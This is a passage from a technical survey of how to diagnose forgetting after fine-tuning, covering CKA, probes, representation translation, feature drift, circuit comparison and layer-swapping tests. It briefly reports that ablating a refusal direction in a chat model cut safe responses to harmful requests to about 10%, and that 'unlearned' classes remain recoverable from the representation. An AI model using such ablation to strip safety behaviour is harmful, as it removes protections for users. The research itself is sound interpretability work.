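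Debiased CKA corrects for this and can range from −1 to 1. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed near zero for unrelated random matrices of every size, while ordinary CKA rose towards 1 as they added columns. They also compared image networks with recordings of brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, debiased CKA fell to zero but ordinary CKA barely changed. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), shuffling the examples or adding noise even raised ordinary CKA. An investigator should therefore report the debiased version, along with its value after shuffling. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) warns that the usual correction can give values that are far too low when the data include only a sample of the neurons. This matters mainly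 for brain recordings, since an investigator can record every neuron in a layer of a model.

### Old and new probes

Unlike CKA, a probe is specific to the old task. For the task of judging whether two texts have the same author, it would predict "same" or "different" from the activations. Let v₀ be a linear probe trained on the base model's representation h₀, and v₁ one trained with the same labelled examples on the fine-tuned model's representation h₁. T(v, h) is the performance of probe v on representation h, measured on examples held out from training. The deep forgetting described earlier is then T(v₀, h₀) − T(v₁, h₁), which *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) calls representation forgetting. Testing the old probe on the new representation as well splits its total loss into two parts:

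T(v₀, h₀) − T(v₀, h₁) = [T(v₀, h₀) − T(v₁, h₁)] + [T(v₁, h₁) − T(v₀, h₁)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains with a new probe, and the second is the loss that a new probe recovers. In case A of the two-dimensional example, the old probe loses 25 percentage points and a new one recovers all of them. In case C, the old probe loses 50 points and a new one recovers 25.

| Result on the fine-tuned model | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
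|---|---|---|
| The old probe works | The information is still encoded as before, so the cause probably lies in the reader | Whether the model's reader relied on the same direction as the probe, and whether the representation changed at other positions |
| The old probe fails but a new one works | The information is there in a different form, so drift may have caused the loss | Whether the reader changed to match, and whether the new probe learned the task afresh from general features of the input |
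| Both fail | The information is gone or much harder to extract | Whether it survives in a nonlinear form, or at another layer or position |

According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at that point in the model.

A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work after the representation has moved considerably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes'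 AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The study examined further training in general rather than forgetting.

If the two kinds of request formed round clouds of equal size, and the only change were a rotation by θ, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation (d′) achieved by the successor's own probe. For the reasoning models this predicts 82–86%, but the old probes kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a request starts with "How", rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction. Neither the angle nor CKA can replace a direct test of the old probe.

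That test should use AUC, because a shift in the probe's scores relative to the threshold can look like a failure here too. In a second set of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38–68% of them, although AUC on this set changed by at most about 0.04. The investigator also has to scale the activations as for the base model, because the probe's weights depend on that scaling.

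### Translating the new representation back

Instead of fitting a new probe, an investigator can try to undo the drift. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, fitted a linear translation from the new representation to the old one, choosing a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

‖W h₁(x) + b − h₀(x)‖²

over the old task's training pictures. They then gave translated activations from test pictures to the old probe. The old probe's score, v₀·(W h₁ + b), is itself a linear function of h₁, so if it works after translation, some linear probe on the untranslated activations works too. Translation is the more demanding test, because W has to reproduce the old activations without access to the class labels.

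They tested a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on three sequences of tasks. One divided the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 pictures into two tasks of five, and the other two used Tiny ImageNet pictures, in two or ten tasks of 20 classes. The boundary was just before the final layer. They compared plain sequential training with three methods designed to reduce forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, LwF trains the network to keep its earlier outputs, and DER++ combines replay with a similar constraint on outputs. On the CIFAR-10 sequence, the network's own accuracy on the first task changed as follows:

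| Training method | After the first task | After the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% |

In both two-task sequences, translation restored all of the old probe's accuracy under LwF and most of it under every other method. The restored accuracies appear in charts, without exact figures. In the ten-task sequence with plain training or EWC, the old probe's accuracy on untranslated activations soon fell to slightly above zero. Translation recovered much of the loss at every stage, but less of it as the tasks accumulated, except under LwF. A three-layer nonlinear translator did no better than the linear one. So most of the damage was a roughly linear movement of the representation, and the rest was either lost information or a change too complicated for either translator.

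Filus and colleagues also followed individual features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. They treated each direction as an estimate of one feature and called it a concept. They trained the autoencoder on the representation just after the model had learned the old task, then kept the autoencoder fixed. Many concepts that had been active on the old pictures, such as one for bison on grass, seemed to vanish after the next task and reappeared after translation.

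For the concepts that did not reappear, they trained classifiers to predict from the new representation whether each concept was present in a picture. They counted a concept as lost only if the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was exactly zero, and they found no such concept. This is weak evidence that the concepts were still readable, because even guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of about 0.17 for a concept present in 10% of the pictures. The incomplete recovery after translation is better evidence, and it suggests that some information did become inaccessible.

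Accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task fell by about 26 percentage points with both plain training and EWC, but the missing concepts were much easier to predict after EWC. The same loss of accuracy can therefore come with quite different damage to the representation.

### Features that stay but respond to different inputs

In language models, a base model's features often remain usable after fine-tuning without translation. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reproduce rose by 7–8%. Switching the text from pretraining documents to conversations accounted for about 5%, and switching the model for only 2–3%. An investigator who gives the two models different text could easily mistake the effect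 of the text for drift.

The old features could still describe the new activations, but the same text often activated different features in the two models. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13–17% of tokens on which the models' activations differed most. Of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, a change they call feature drift.

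Their causal evidence concerns refusal, a behaviour that fine-tuning added. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests and combined them into one direction. Removing that direction from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%. They also built a direction from the 64 features that were most selective in the base model, only five of which were in the first set. Removing this second direction left the share at about 70%. Fine-tuning had apparently given existing features a new role.

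Drift of this kind could also cause forgetting if a feature that the old task relied on stopped responding to the right inputs. A low overlap between active features doesn't establish that, because each autoencoder had 65,536 features for a space of a few thousand dimensions and may be able to rebuild a rotated activation from neighbouring features. A linear translation would help to separate the two explanations. If the old features respond to their old inputs again afterwards, the representation had mainly moved.

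Greater overlap between features' directions doesn't prove damage either. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with replay on artificial data whose true features they knew. They measured each feature's strength R (the length of its vector) and its overlap S (the sum of the squared projections of all other features onto its direction). The allocated capacity described earlier combines the two as R²/(R² + S). Overlap generally grew as tasks accumulated, but the features that lost the most strength were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features held up well even when they overlapped with many others. Forgetting in this study means a shrinking vector, which a reader could compensate for, so the result helps decide which features to check first but doesn't explain lost accuracy.

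### When the output and the representation disagree

The earlier unlearning experiments on image classifiers suggest that information can survive in the representation after it has disappeared from the output. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to make a ResNet-18 forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then froze each network and trained a new linear probe on all ten classes. They also trained reference networks from scratch without the forgotten class. The last column of the table gives the average CKA between each network and the reference networks on pictures of that class.

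| Network | Output accuracy on the class | New probe's accuracy on the class | CKA with reference networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Trained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.63 |

After unlearning with POUR-P, the network never gave the right answer for the class, but a probe identified 83.4% of its pictures. A probe reached 45.1% even in a network trained without the class, so only the 38 points above that baseline are evidence that the representation survived. The original network scored 53 points above the baseline. POUR-P changes only the representation just before the final layer, so there would be no drift if the boundary between representation and circuit were drawn one layer lower.

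The probe and CKA give conflicting results here. Of the four methods in the table, POUR-P leaves the representation closest to the reference networks by CKA but furthest from them by the probe. SCRUB comes closest by the probe, but its CKA of 0.52 is far below the 0.80 typical of two reference networks. The 0.80 also shows that randomness in training alone can put CKA well below 1.

Another method, UNSIR, damaged the whole representation. It lowered the probe's accuracy to 54% on the forgotten class and to 24% on the other nine. The first figure alone could be mistaken for successful erasure, so someone diagnosing forgetting should also run the same probes on abilities that fine-tuning left intact.

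A network with a high probe score may still recover slowly. Yong and colleagues retrained some of the networks on five pictures of the forgotten class. The network treated with SSD returned to 90% accuracy on that class in all three runs, after 25 to 35 passes through the data. The network treated with Amnesiac never reached 90% within the allotted training, although its probe score had been slightly higher.

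Language models show a similar gap. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two-choice questions with randomly chosen answers. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell to near 50%. A new linear probe, trained on the fine-tuned model's activations at the fifth-to-last layer, could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as before fine-tuning. This rules out a complete loss of the information, but because the probe was new, it does not distinguish drift from a change in the last few layers. A probe trained before fine-tuning could have helped to distinguish them.

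### Why a successful probe is not evidence of use

A probe shows what a classifier chosen by the investigator can extract from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites another finding that probes were highly accurate for properties the model did not need.

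A probe's score means little without controls, partly because the activations depend entirely on the input. If they preserve enough of it, a sufficiently powerful probe can itself compute any property that is computable from the input. It would then succeed even on a model that had never learned the old task. Simple linear probes reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Shuffled labels provide two such controls, which test different things. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers shuffle the labels of the training examples and test the probe on the true labels. A score above chance would point to a fault in the evaluation. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead give each word a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

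selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe on a Llama model included an object's colour in its top ten predictions 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the corresponding control probe. The control did at least as well as the real probe in all six models tested, so the high scores were no evidence that the activations encoded the colour.

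Probe accuracy can also understate a real difference. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* reports one comparison in which a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control. But encoding the labels using the activations took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. The gap is wider because this measure also reflects how hard the labels are to learn.

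Probes should also be compared with a classifier that receives only the text. On the prompts that Tsatsos used for training, where safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73 and the base-model probes 0.88 to 0.93. On the second set of prompts, the classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so the weakest probe was hardly better than a classifier that counts short strings of letters. Fine-tuning does not change the text baseline, so it is a useful floor. If a text-only classifier scores 0.73 and fine-tuning lowers the score of a freshly trained probe from 0.91 to 0.75, the model has lost nearly everything that the probe could read beyond the text, even though 0.75 may look respectable.

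The test examples should also differ in kind from the training examples. Tsatsos held out whole groups of prompts, with each type of safe request in the same group as the unsafe requests that used the same words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* likewise leaves entire types of scenario out of training. A random split could leave near-duplicates of the test examples in the training set, and a new probe might recover the old task by matching test examples to them.

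None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test that, the investigator has to change the activations and observe the output. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing the directions that carried a property. For comparison, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any large enough disturbance can make a model worse.

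## Comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning

Intervening on a model's components one at a time shows which of them perform a task. An investigator can use this method to find the old task's circuit in the base model, then examine what fine-tuning did to it.

### Finding a circuit

Suppose the task is to complete "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a drink to", where the right answer is Tom. The investigator pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the second "Ann" becomes "Tom", so that the right answer becomes Ann. The investigator runs the model on both prompts and records its activations. In activation patching, the investigator then runs the model on the clean prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for Tom shrinks, that component carries information about which name occurred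 twice. Ablation is a cruder version that replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many prompts.

Patching also works on a single connection, so that one component receives the corrupted value from another while the rest of the model still receives the clean value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 connections in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. They used ACDC, which tests connections one by one and drops those whose removal hardly changes the output. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect, and the investigator keeps the highest-scoring few per cent.

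What remains is a candidate circuit C. To evaluate it in a model M, the investigator keeps the circuit's activations from the clean prompt and replaces all others with corrupted ones. If F(M) is the full model's average score on the task and F(C|M) is the score with only the circuit intact, then

faithfulness = F(C|M) / F(M).

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. The ratio can be misleading if the model scores above zero even when everything is corrupted. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, therefore subtract the fully corrupted score, F(∅|M), from both parts:

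corrected faithfulness = (F(C|M) − F(∅|M)) / (F(M) − F(∅|M)).

If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the fully corrupted model 1, the simple ratio is 0.67 but the corrected ratio is 0.5.

The evaluation also has to cut the connections that the method excluded from the circuit. Many studies instead keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including the excluded ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

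Faithfulness is relative to the model's own performance, so it doesn't measure skill. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a circuit with a faithfulness above 80% for continuing number sequences in a model that got only 16% of them right. A faithful circuit in a model that has forgotten the old task may likewise accurately describe how the model fails. If F(M) has dropped to nearly zero, dividing by it also makes faithfulness unstable. Investigators diagnosing forgetting should report F(C|M) and F(M) separately, using a graded score instead of accuracy.

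### Components, connections and function

After finding a circuit in each model, an investigator can compare the circuits' components, compare their connections, or run the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model. These comparisons can give different results. All the heads may stay in the circuit but take input from different sources, and a circuit with the same components and connections may no longer do the task because its weights have changed.

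Wang and colleagues made the first two comparisons on arithmetic tasks that models were learning, so their results concern gains. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of connections. Their change rate is

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (items that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints t and t+1) / (items in the initial circuit),

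where the items are either components or connections and n is the number of steps between checkpoints. In three tasks examined in detail, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Connections also changed more under full fine-tuning and under several methods that train only a few parameters. Most of the altered connections were in the middle layers, so whether they count as part of the representation or the reader depends on where the boundary lies.

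Part of this difference probably comes from how changes are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so even random changes would affect connections more. The rate also counts a connection twice if it leaves the circuit and later returns, so it measures turnover rather than the net difference between the base and fine-tuned models.

Some of the changes were meaningful, however. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the parameters to five randomly chosen layers.

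Running one model's circuit inside the other is a more direct test of function. Owusu and colleagues did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in the prompt to pull an answer towards it. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen and a Llama model, again keeping 5% of the connections. In every comparison, the two versions' circuits shared 64–66% of their connections, but how well the base model's circuit worked in the tuned model varied widely:

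| Tuned model and irrelevant number | Corrected faithfulness of its own circuit | Of the base model's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low number | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, high number | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, low number | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama, high number | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Random sets of connections scored about zero. The score of 1.86 means the circuit alone produced nearly twice the full model's effect, so the rest of the model must have been counteracting it. In the opposite direction, the tuned Qwen model's circuit for low numbers scored 0.29 in the base model, compared with 0.92 for the base model's own circuit. All these models showed anchoring, which is a bias rather than a lost ability, but the results still show that overlap predicts function poorly.

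The same test can narrow down the cause of forgetting when the circuit was found in the base model on the old task. If the circuit does the task better on its own than the full fine-tuned model does, something outside the circuit is interfering, possibly a late addition like the "wrapper" in the letter-counting experiment. If the circuit fails on its own, the damage is in its components, in the connections between them, or in what they now receive from the input. Both results are hard to interpret if the circuit was not faithful in the base model, so its faithfulness there is a necessary baseline.

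### How much overlap to expect

Several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits in a single network that reproduced its behaviour without error. Language models also contain redundant routes to the same answer, and a method that looks for a small circuit has to leave some of them out. A slight change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. Finding different circuits in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently.

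Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in five Pythia models to measure how much a discovered circuit changes when the words in the task change but the model doesn't. They repeated circuit discovery in each model with new words of similar frequency, then compared the selected connections using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections shared by both circuits divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B.

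Circuits found with words of different frequencies overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032, and this gap was statistically reliable in every model. However, connections found with only one group of words improved accuracy nearly as much on the other groups as on that group, which is evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The same tests detected a functional difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so they were capable of finding one.

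Other tasks give similarly unstable circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, randomly resampled each set of prompts 100 times and found a circuit for each resample. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this index exceeds 0.8. Circuits can overlap little because several are equally valid or because the estimates are noisy, and using more prompts would reduce only the noise. In either case, a single comparison between a base and a fine-tuned model overstates the change.

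Repeating the discovery several times within each model, with different prompts and random seeds, shows how much circuits vary without any fine-tuning. If circuits from the same model overlap by 0.56 on average and circuits from the original and fine-tuned models overlap by 0.54, there is little sign of rewiring. If the overlap between the two models is 0.30, fine-tuning probably changed the circuit. Connections that recur in most runs are also a better basis for comparison than those from any single run. Wang and colleagues checked how stable their circuits were when they altered the arithmetic problems, but they did not subtract that variation from the change rates, so the turnover they measured is hard to interpret.

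The method and prompts must also be the same for both models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less (a Jaccard index of 0.23) than circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56 on average). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a model may use different mechanisms for variants of a task, so changing the prompts can do more than add statistical noise.

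High overlap between two circuits doesn't guarantee that they function the same way. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically discovered circuit for the indirect object identification task that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually identified circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

These baselines matter for studies that directly link circuit change to forgetting, such as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers among those the model generates. They report that the supervised model forgot more of its earlier abilities, and propose that reinforcement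 learning better preserved the circuits behind those abilities.

To find the circuits, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version that changed the answer key, the molecule or the type of task. Each attention head h received a mask value mₕ between 0 and 1, which mixed its activations from the two versions:

activation used = (1 − mₕ) × original + mₕ × altered.

Training adjusted the masks to make the altered question's answer more likely, while penalizing the sum of all mask values. The masks gradually moved towards 0 or 1, and the heads with high values formed the circuit. A random selection of 46% of all heads would include, on average, 46% of the base model's circuit.

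| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Share of base circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 297 | 51.6% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

The supervised model kept 6 percentage points more of the base circuit than expected by chance, and the reinforcement-learning model kept 17 points more. The difference between the models is too large to be explained by chance. But the paper doesn't report running circuit discovery more than once on the same model. If two runs on the base model shared only 70% of their heads, the reinforcement-learning model's 68% overlap would mean almost no loss, and the supervised model's 52% would mean a much smaller loss than it appears. It is also hard to identify the specific mechanism of a task from a circuit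 that contains half of all heads.

The order of training also complicates the comparison. According to the study's methods, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. If it started from the version in the table, that model had already lost nearly half of the base circuit, so the later rise to 68% would be recovery or measurement noise, not preservation. However, the study's chart of circuit retention during training starts both methods at 100%. The study also found that the reinforcement-learning model's outputs had moved further from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that distance between outputs is a poor predictor of forgetting, but starting from the supervised model would help explain it, because two stages of training give a model more opportunity to move.

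The larger gap in the argument is that the study looks for circuits only for the new task, and not for the forgotten abilities, which were in areas such as common-sense reasoning, following instructions and programming. Some of the lost heads might support these abilities too, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different tasks share most of their components. But in the model that paper examined most closely, the shared components were mainly feed-forward blocks, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues left out.

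The study also does not test whether losing the circuit caused the forgetting. The researchers disrupted individual heads to measure their importance for the science questions, but they did not restore the lost heads and retest the old tasks. Across heads, they found no clear relation between importance in the base model and the later change in mask value, so neither kind of training seems to have targeted the most important heads. The study gives no accuracy figures for the old tasks, so readers cannot compare the drop in performance with the change in the circuit. Circuit loss is a plausible cause of the forgetting, but it is equally plausible that more disruptive training changes circuits and harms old abilities independently.

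### When a head's input has changed

Even a change that exceeds the baseline may come from drift in lower layers, which can alter what a head attends to without changing the head's parameters. Suppose a head gives the correct name a raw attention score of 2 and another name a score of 0. Softmax converts these scores to attention weights of 88% and 12%. If drift makes the scores equal, each name gets 50% and the head no longer picks out the correct one.

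Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, seem to have found a case of this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They studied the task with the two names, using a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand. In it, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers steer them away from the name that occurs twice. They fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended in a random name instead of the right one. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, which they traced to the S-inhibition heads now suppressing both names. If the boundary lies between the two groups of heads, representation drift caused the name movers' failure.

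Both groups changed when the training sentences ended in the repeated name. After five passes through the data, the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score had fallen from an average of 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and disabling the S-inhibition heads hardly affected the output any more. Because this training taught wrong answers to the original task, it may change a circuit in a more concentrated way than training on an unrelated task that causes forgetting as a side effect.

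When Chhabra and colleagues instead trained the model on correct sentences, the original circuit still accounted for about 80% of the improved model's score after three passes, and for 98% after 100. Most of the gain thus came from components already in the circuit. This agrees with an earlier study of entity tracking, in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Comparing only which components were in the circuit before and after training would have shown no change in these components.

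Patching within a single model can't show whether a head or its input changed, because the head always receives that model's own states. To separate these explanations, the investigator has to run each model's version of the head on the other model's input. Single-model patching also tends to pick out heads that gather or route a signal rather than the parameters that produce it, according to *Weight Patching* (2026).

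## Swapping internal states and layers between the two models

Probes and circuit maps can be used to compare the two models, but they don't show which change made the fine-tuned model less accurate. To find out, an investigator can build a hybrid with the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number or width of the layers, so either model's upper layers can run directly on the other's internal states.

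### The four-cell test

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou runs the same input through all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Let U_B and U_D be the states that reach the boundary in the base and the fine-tuned model, and let L_B and L_D be the layers above it. At a point in the text where the models would continue differently, t⁺ is the token the fine-tuned model prefers and t⁻ the token the base model prefers. Each combination gets the score

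Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻),

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the fine-tuned ones changes this score by

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

when the lower layers come from the base model, and by

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

when they come from the fine-tuned model. The interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. If it is near zero, the new upper layers have the same effect on either model's states. If it is positive, they have more effect on the states they were trained with.

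To study forgetting, the investigator scores old-task questions instead, with t⁺ as the right answer and t⁻ as a wrong answer chosen in advance. Let A(i, j) be the average score, or simply the accuracy, with lower layers from model i and upper layers from model j, where 0 is the base model and 1 the fine-tuned model. Then

loss from the lower layers alone = A(0,0) − A(1,0)

loss from the upper layers alone = A(0,0) − A(0,1)

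total loss = A(0,0) − A(1,1)

interaction = A(0,0) + A(1,1) − A(1,0) − A(0,1).

The last line is Zhou's C with the terms rearranged. It equals the sum of the two separate losses minus the total loss, so a positive interaction means that the two changes together do less harm than the sum of their separate harms.

Suppose the four accuracies on an old task are as follows:

| | Base upper layers | Fine-tuned upper layers |
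|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 90% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned lower layers | 60% | 70% |

Changing only the lower layers lowers the score by 30 points, and changing only the upper layers lowers it by 5. If these losses added up, the fine-tuned model would score 55%. It scores 70%, so the interaction is +15 points. On the new representation, the fine-tuned upper layers score 10 points higher than the old ones, which suggests that the upper layers have partly adapted to the drift.

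Because of the interaction, the 20-point loss cannot be divided uniquely between drift and rewiring. Replacing the lower layers first reduces accuracy from 90% to 60%, and then replacing the upper layers raises it to 70%. In this order, the lower layers account for a loss of 30 points and the upper layers for a gain of 10. Replacing the upper layers first reduces accuracy from 90% to 85%, and then replacing the lower layers reduces it to 70%, so the upper layers account for a loss of 5 points and the lower layers for a loss of 15. Averaged over both orders, the lower layers account for a loss of 22.5 points and the upper layers for a gain of 2.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide up an interaction, but only a convention, so a diagnosis that uses it should also include the four accuracies.

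The order also matters for repairs. Putting the base model's lower layers back into the fine-tuned model raises accuracy from 70% to 85%. Putting back only the base model's upper layers lowers accuracy to 60%, even though the fine-tuned upper layers perform worse than the base model's on the old representation.

Other patterns call for other diagnoses:

| Pattern | Base model | Only lower layers changed | Only upper layers changed | Fine-tuned model | Interaction |
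|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift does the damage | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| The reader does the damage | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| The reader has adapted fully | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% | +50 |
| The changes do most harm together | 90% | 85% | 85% | 60% | −20 |

The third row is the earlier two-dimensional example, with features and reader rotating together by 60 degrees. Each hybrid loses 25 points although the fine-tuned model loses none, so a single swap could make harmless drift look damaging. The last row could arise if the base model had two routes to the answer and each change blocked one.

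Accuracy can show an interaction between two changes even when their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits on every question and each change reduces the lead by 2. Either change alone leaves a lead of 1 and an accuracy of 100%, but both together leave a lead of −1 and an accuracy of zero. The interaction is −100 points in accuracy and zero in logits, so the test also needs a graded score, such as the logit lead.

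Sampling error matters more for the interaction than for a single accuracy, because the interaction combines four accuracies. If each cell of the worked example used a separate set of 500 questions, the interaction's standard error would be about 3.7 points. Using the same questions in all four cells usually reduces this error. Zhou estimates it by resampling whole prompts, which keeps the four scores for each prompt together.

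### Running the hybrids

Both models must receive exactly the same tokens, and the swap has to replace the state at every position, since the upper layers can use all of them. Language models normally store attention results for earlier tokens to save time, but reusing one model's stored results in the other would mix the models in an uncontrolled way, so Zhou recomputed each hybrid over the whole text. To check the procedure, Zhou also inserted each model's own states back into it, which reproduced its original outputs exactly.

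Zhou uses the fine-tuned model's final output step, which turns the last state into logits, in all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Using the base model's output step instead hardly changed the average interaction (1.70 logits instead of 1.68). A study of forgetting needs more care here, because fine-tuning may have damaged the output step. If so, sharing the base model's step would hide the damage. Sharing the fine-tuned model's step would spread it to all four combinations, and the combination of base lower and base upper layers would no longer be the base model. Keeping each model's output step attached to its own upper layers avoids both problems.

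### What the test has found

Zhou's results all concern behaviour that training added or altered, so they show what the test can detect rather than how abilities disappear. OpenMath2 is a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers shifted the score towards OpenMath2's preferred token by 3.43 logits when run on the base model's states and by 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's states. The difference is within the margin of error. A large change in the late layers can therefore work just as well on states from a model that never had the mathematical training.

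Instruction tuning gave a different result. In the five pairs of released models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 logits when run on the base model's states and 2.44 when run on the tuned model's states. About two thirds of their effect depended on changes in the earlier layers. Someone who swapped late layers only within the fine-tuned models would see a large effect in both cases. They might then conclude, wrongly for instruction tuning, that the late layers had learned the behaviour by themselves.

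Zhou then tested whether the training task affects the interaction. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to give an answer in one of four forms: plain text, JSON, XML, or spelled backwards. One copy of each model learned to follow ordinary instructions, and the other learned to follow invented codes such as "DAX". The problems, target responses and number of training steps were the same, and every copy chose the requested form at least 99.8% of the time. Yet the interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the invented codes in Qwen and 4.18 higher in Llama, and it was higher in all three training runs on each model. A plausible explanation is that the base model could already interpret ordinary instructions, whereas the earlier layers had to learn to interpret the codes.

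The sign of the interaction was less consistent than the shift. In Llama, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. Still, the experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically while dividing the work differently between their layers. Likewise, two models with the same loss on an old task could have become worse at it because of changes in different parts of the network.

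The choice of prompts can hide an interaction. After further training on biomedical text, the interaction was 0.02 logits on general prompts and 0.28 on biomedical ones. A study of forgetting should therefore use prompts from the old task. The interaction was positive in all five families at all seven boundaries tested, but its size depended on the boundary. Averaged over the families, it was 1.80 logits with the boundary halfway up the model and 0.34 with only the final layer above it.

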